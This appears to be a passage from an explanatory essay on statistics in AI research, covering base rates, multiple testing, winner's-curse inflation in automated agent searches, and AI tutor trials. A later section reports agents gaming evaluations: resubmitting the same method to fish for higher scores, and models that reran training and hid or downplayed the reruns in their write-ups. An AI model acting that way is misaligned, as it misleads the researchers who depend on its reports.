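In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 19 newer modifications and a model with 1.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). They trained the unmodified model with three different seeds, and its average scores on 12 benchmarks were 48.2%, 48.2% and 48.5%, a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Six modifications scored more than two standard deviations above the average of those runs, six scored more than two below it, and seven were in between.

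Two of the six improvements passed the Bonferroni correction, and five passed the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. One of the two that passed Bonferroni then failed in a model of 3 billion parameters, where training broke down with all three seeds. The other, a modification called Softpick, raised the average score by 0.9 points.

Even these counts are probably too high. Because three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise and the baseline average is itself uncertain, a useless modification would beat the baseline by two standard deviations about 11% of the time, not 2.5%. About two of the 19 would therefore do so by luck even if none worked. Subtracting those leaves a base rate of very roughly 20%. Zhao and colleagues also trained Softpick with three seeds, and that comparison gives a p-value of 0.005. This would be good evidence if Softpick were the only idea tested, but it is above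 the Bonferroni threshold for 19 ideas, which is 0.0026.

The success rate also depends on what "works" means. Zhao and colleagues trained every modification with the same recipe, without tuning. This suits a developer who wants to add a change to an existing system, but it may underestimate a change that needs its own settings. The choice of measure can matter more. Sigmoid attention, for example, raised prediction error, the usual training measure, by only 2.4% over the baseline, but lowered the benchmark average by 16 points.

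All these modifications had already passed a test before somebody published them as improvements. The base rate among everything researchers try must be lower, and it can't be calculated from public records. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, makes this point about a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The contest's history lists the ideas that worked, including four recent ones credited to AI agents, but leaves out those that failed.

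Automated searches can keep a record of failed experiments. Fortune (2026) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent work for two days on training a small language model. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, a win rate of 2.9%. Chance alone would produce nearly as many, since 700 useless changes would give about 17 or 18 significant improvements at the usual threshold. Karpathy then applied all 20 changes to a larger model, which trained 11% faster. This fresh test is much better evidence than the count of wins that at least one of the changes works, but it doesn't show how many contributed.

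### Cheap ideas and the base rate

A few years ago, each such experiment took up a researcher's time. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, AI agents did 800 hours of research for about $18,000, or $22 an hour including the cost of training models. People who spend their own time on each test discard most of their ideas untested, which raises the base rate among the ideas they do test. They have less reason to be selective when a test costs a few dollars.

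Suppose a lab used to test 1,000 ideas a year, of which 10% worked. It now tests 10,000, and the extra ideas are all useless, so the base rate falls to 1%:

| | 1,000 ideas, 100 work | 10,000 ideas, 100 work |
|---|---|---|
| Working and significant | 80 | 80 |
| Useless and significant | 45 | 495 |
| Share of significant results that are false | 36% | 86% |

The tests are as sound as before, but most of the lab's significant results are now false.

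Some of the extra ideas probably work. If 1% of them do, the lab gets 152 real improvements instead of 80, and 76% of its significant results are false. The lab is better off than before if it can find out which results are real, and the most efficient way to do that is to repeat the tests that gave significant results. In the second column of the table, 575 significant results need a second test, and 89 of those need a third. The repeats add less than 7% to the number of tests and leave about 51 working ideas and one useless one. Getting the share of significant results that are false down to 5% with a single test would take a threshold of about 0.0004, and each of the 10,000 tests would have to be about 2.4 times as large to keep 80% power.

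This calculation assumes that people try worse ideas when testing is easy. Ideas from AI aren't necessarily worse than ideas from people, and the evidence on that has shifted. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier studies, AI-generated ideas often looked convincing but didn't work when human researchers carried them out. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended research problems, measuring how much computing each needed to reach a given score. A separate agent wrote all the code. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt, though the uncertainty range is wide (1.15 to 4.37) because there were only eight problems. A researcher who wastes fewer experiments is in effect testing ideas with a higher base rate of success.

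Inventing a new method is harder than the work in *TasteVal*, though, which supplies the problem and measures progress by a score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each (a GPU is the kind of chip that trains AI models). The models had to develop a training technique as good as one that people had recently published and that the models hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human method's gain after adjustment for its slower training, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

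The share of AI-generated ideas that work depends on the kind of problem, as it does for human ideas, so a lab will have to measure it on its own problems.

### The best of many on one benchmark

A low base rate is easily confused with another effect of cheap ideas. When a team tries many versions and reports the best score, that score is partly luck, and the luck grows with the number of versions. If all the versions are useless, this is how far above the true score the best one will come out on average:

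| Useless versions tried | Lead of the best one, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 2.2 |
| 150 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |

The false positive risk, by contrast, doesn't grow with the number of tests as long as the base rate stays the same.

Most significant results can be false even when the top-scoring idea very probably works. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 ideas work, and each has a true effect of 2.8 standard errors, which gives 80% power. Among the significant results, 86% will be false. But the best useless idea will score about 3.2 standard errors above the baseline and the best working idea about 4.3, so the overall winner very probably works, though its measured gain will be about 50% larger than its true gain. A team that launches only the winner should therefore worry mainly about the size of the improvement, while the base rate should concern a team that builds on every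 significant result.

A test that played no part in choosing the winner avoids exaggerating how well it works. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes how to arrange one. Five AI agents at a time tried to train a small language model out of one bad habit, such as deception or sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs). Scores on three to five benchmarks for each habit guided the search for up to 48 hours. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), the number of methods tried for each of the ten habits ranged from 44 for reward hacking (gaming the stated goal instead of doing what the user wants) to 221 for sycophancy.

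For each habit, the researchers held back a further benchmark that the agents never saw. On all ten habits, the method with the best score in the search also beat the untrained model on this benchmark. If these methods had been useless, each would have had about an even chance of doing this, and all ten would have done it about once in 1,000 times. The researchers then used the same benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it was no longer an unbiased test. They therefore tested the chosen methods with Petri, a system that holds conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The methods did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison.

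This is strong evidence that the methods work, much stronger than the scores from the search. It is weaker evidence that the agents have better ideas than people. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the ten habits, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the agents made about 150 attempts at each habit, while the people contributed between one and seven ideas per habit. If each human idea had the same chance of being the best as each AI attempt, an AI method would still nearly always win on any one habit, and AI methods would win on all seven about three times in four. The people also couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

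Their check for side effects keeps out methods that do severe damage, but passing it is weak evidence that a method does no harm, because a nonsignificant result can miss a real effect. They measured the model's general abilities on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, and rejected a method only if its 95% confidence interval on one of the tests lay entirely below the untrained model's interval. On a test of 1,000 questions with a score near 70%, the score would have to fall by almost 6 points for the method to be rejected, so a method that truly lowered the score by 5 points would usually pass.

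Si and colleagues ran a similar search, with up to 500 ideas, for better ways to train a small model in mathematics. The best idea raised the model's accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%. Each idea's score was the highest accuracy the model reached on the validation questions at any point in training, so the search picked a maximum both within each run and across runs. Luck can't account for most of the gain. With 1,000 questions, the best of 500 useless ideas would score about 5 points above the baseline by chance, and the winner scored 21 points above it. In a second search, for faster training, the researchers ran the winner again on different hardware, where it reached the target in 19.7 minutes, compared with 35.9 for the baseline.

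Some agents have deliberately exploited chance variation in scores. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a higher score. One such rerun reached the top three for its habit. In Epoch AI's test, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both reran nearly identical training and reported the better results. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left its reruns out of its write-up entirely. Ioannidis included this kind of selective reporting in his bias term, but a program can do it hundreds of times overnight.

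Reading AI agents' logs is a poor way to catch lucky results. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three research runs at Arcadia Impact, reports that each run produced a couple of hundred batches of code changes, and that researchers who read through them often came away with wrong impressions. Rules that make it hard to succeed by luck work better. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026), 18 models competed to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times with random seeds it couldn't change. The average error had to be far enough below the target that a recipe whose true average error equalled the target would do that well by luck only about once in 1,000 tries.

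The agents found mostly the same ideas, and Prime Intellect attributes the gap between strong and weak models largely to how the models tested those ideas. Weaker models gave up on a whole family of ideas after one bad run and discarded gains too small to set a record alone. Stronger ones ran borderline ideas with three seeds, and with eight only when the odds looked good. They also retested old ideas whenever the recipe changed. Kimi K3 removed two components that had produced its previous record, because a later change had made them useless. In 42 of about 100 runs, the agents discovered that results vary slightly even when the same recipe is repeated with the same seed, but much less than they vary between seeds. They could therefore compare two recipes on a shared seed, which has the same advantage as giving two models the same questions.

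Chance also affects the competitors' ranking. Two runs by the same model ended about 54 steps apart after 24 hours, so the 10-step difference between Opus 5 (2,920) and Kimi K3 (2,930) is too small to rank one above the other. Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, a lead much larger than the gap between those two runs, though its best run also lasted longest.

### Trials of AI tutors

Tests of AI tools on people have far fewer observations, and people vary much more than training runs do. Education is a good place to apply the base rate because it has a long record of large randomised trials and because researchers reported three trials of AI tutors in 2026.

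In *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs Are Often Uninformative*, Hugues Lortie-Forgues and Matthew Inglis (2019) collected 141 trials of programmes meant to raise school achievement, with more than 1.2 million pupils in total. One British and one American public body had commissioned the trials. On average, the programmes raised test scores by 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The 95% confidence intervals were 0.30 standard deviations wide on average, which implies a standard error of about 0.077.

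A trial with that standard error has about 12% power to detect an effect of 0.06, and only estimates above 0.15 are significant. Any significant gain from a programme with the average effect is therefore at least 2.5 times the true effect. The trials are this imprecise despite their size mainly because pupils are grouped in classes and schools, and pupils in one class share a teacher, much as groups of DROP questions share a passage. If a tenth of the variation in scores lies between classes, 900 pupils in 30 classes give only about as much precision as 230 unrelated pupils.

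The three results for AI tutors are very different from one another:

- In Sierra Leone, eight weeks of teacher-led use of Google's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, according to Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026). The company describes that as more than a year of typical progress.
- In 18 middle schools in Tennessee, the practice website Khan Academy with an AI tutor produced small gains, similar to those without the tutor. Oreopoulos and Low (2026) report in *One Click Away* that students seldom used it.
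- At a US university, access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations in a comparison of sections of the same course, which covered 30 instructors. The source is *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026).

The Tennessee result is what the record would lead us to expect. The gain in Sierra Leone is more than four times the average in the record, so it is a natural candidate for shrinkage. Because past effects centre on 0.06 and not on zero, the estimate moves towards 0.06:

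**best estimate = 0.06 + weight × (0.26 − 0.06)**

The weight comes from the same formula as for the website changes. The table assumes the record's typical standard error of 0.077 and tries three values for the spread of true effects, since the average alone doesn't determine it:

| Standard deviation of true effects | Weight | Best estimate | Chance that the true gain is at least 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
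| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.12 | Below 0.1% |
| 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 11% |
| 0.20 | 0.87 | 0.23 | 36% |

In every row, the chance that the tutor helped at all is above 99%, so the record gives no reason to doubt that it did, though it suggests that the gain was probably smaller than the published 0.26. The best estimate in the middle row is about three-quarters of that figure. Even 0.12 would be twice the average for the programmes in the record. A more precise trial would need less shrinkage. With a standard error of 0.05, the estimate in the middle row would be 0.22.

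There are good reasons to think the older record doesn't fit AI tutors. It comes from British and American schools, where pupils in the comparison group have trained teachers, books and equipment. A tutor may add much more where schools lack these. A language model can also answer whatever a pupil asks, while older educational software could respond only in ways its programmers had planned. And AI tutors improve with every new model, so the product tested in a trial may be out of date by the time the results appear.

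Other features of the record probably do carry over. Many programmes work in a demonstration and then have small effects because teachers and pupils hardly use them, and the Tennessee trial suggests the same is true of AI tutors. The record is useful because the public bodies chose their trials in advance and published the disappointing ones. But the gain in Sierra Leone was reported by the tutor's maker, and companies have less reason to publicise failed pilots. If successful trials are more likely to be published, the estimate should shrink further than the table shows.

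The university result is the best evidence that the older record covers too narrow a range of effects. If true effects had a standard deviation of 0.10 around 0.06, and the trial had the typical standard error, an estimate of −0.37 would be about 3.4 standard deviations below the expected value. Part of the gap may come from the outcome, since the trial measured university grades and the record uses school tests, and students who let a tutor do the work can lose marks in an exam without it. But the results from Sierra Leone and the university are 0.63 apart, far more than noise of this size could explain. The effects of AI tutoring seem to vary widely with the pupils, the subject and how a teacher uses it.

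A wide spread in true effects means the estimate from Sierra Leone should be shrunk less, so the tutor probably did help those pupils by nearly as much as the trial found. It also makes that estimate a worse guide to the effect in other schools. With so few trials of AI tutors, a gain close to the old average of 0.06 and a real loss are both plausible in another country. Someone deciding whether to buy a tutor for schools there would learn more from first running a trial in some of them than from a better calculation using the existing trials.
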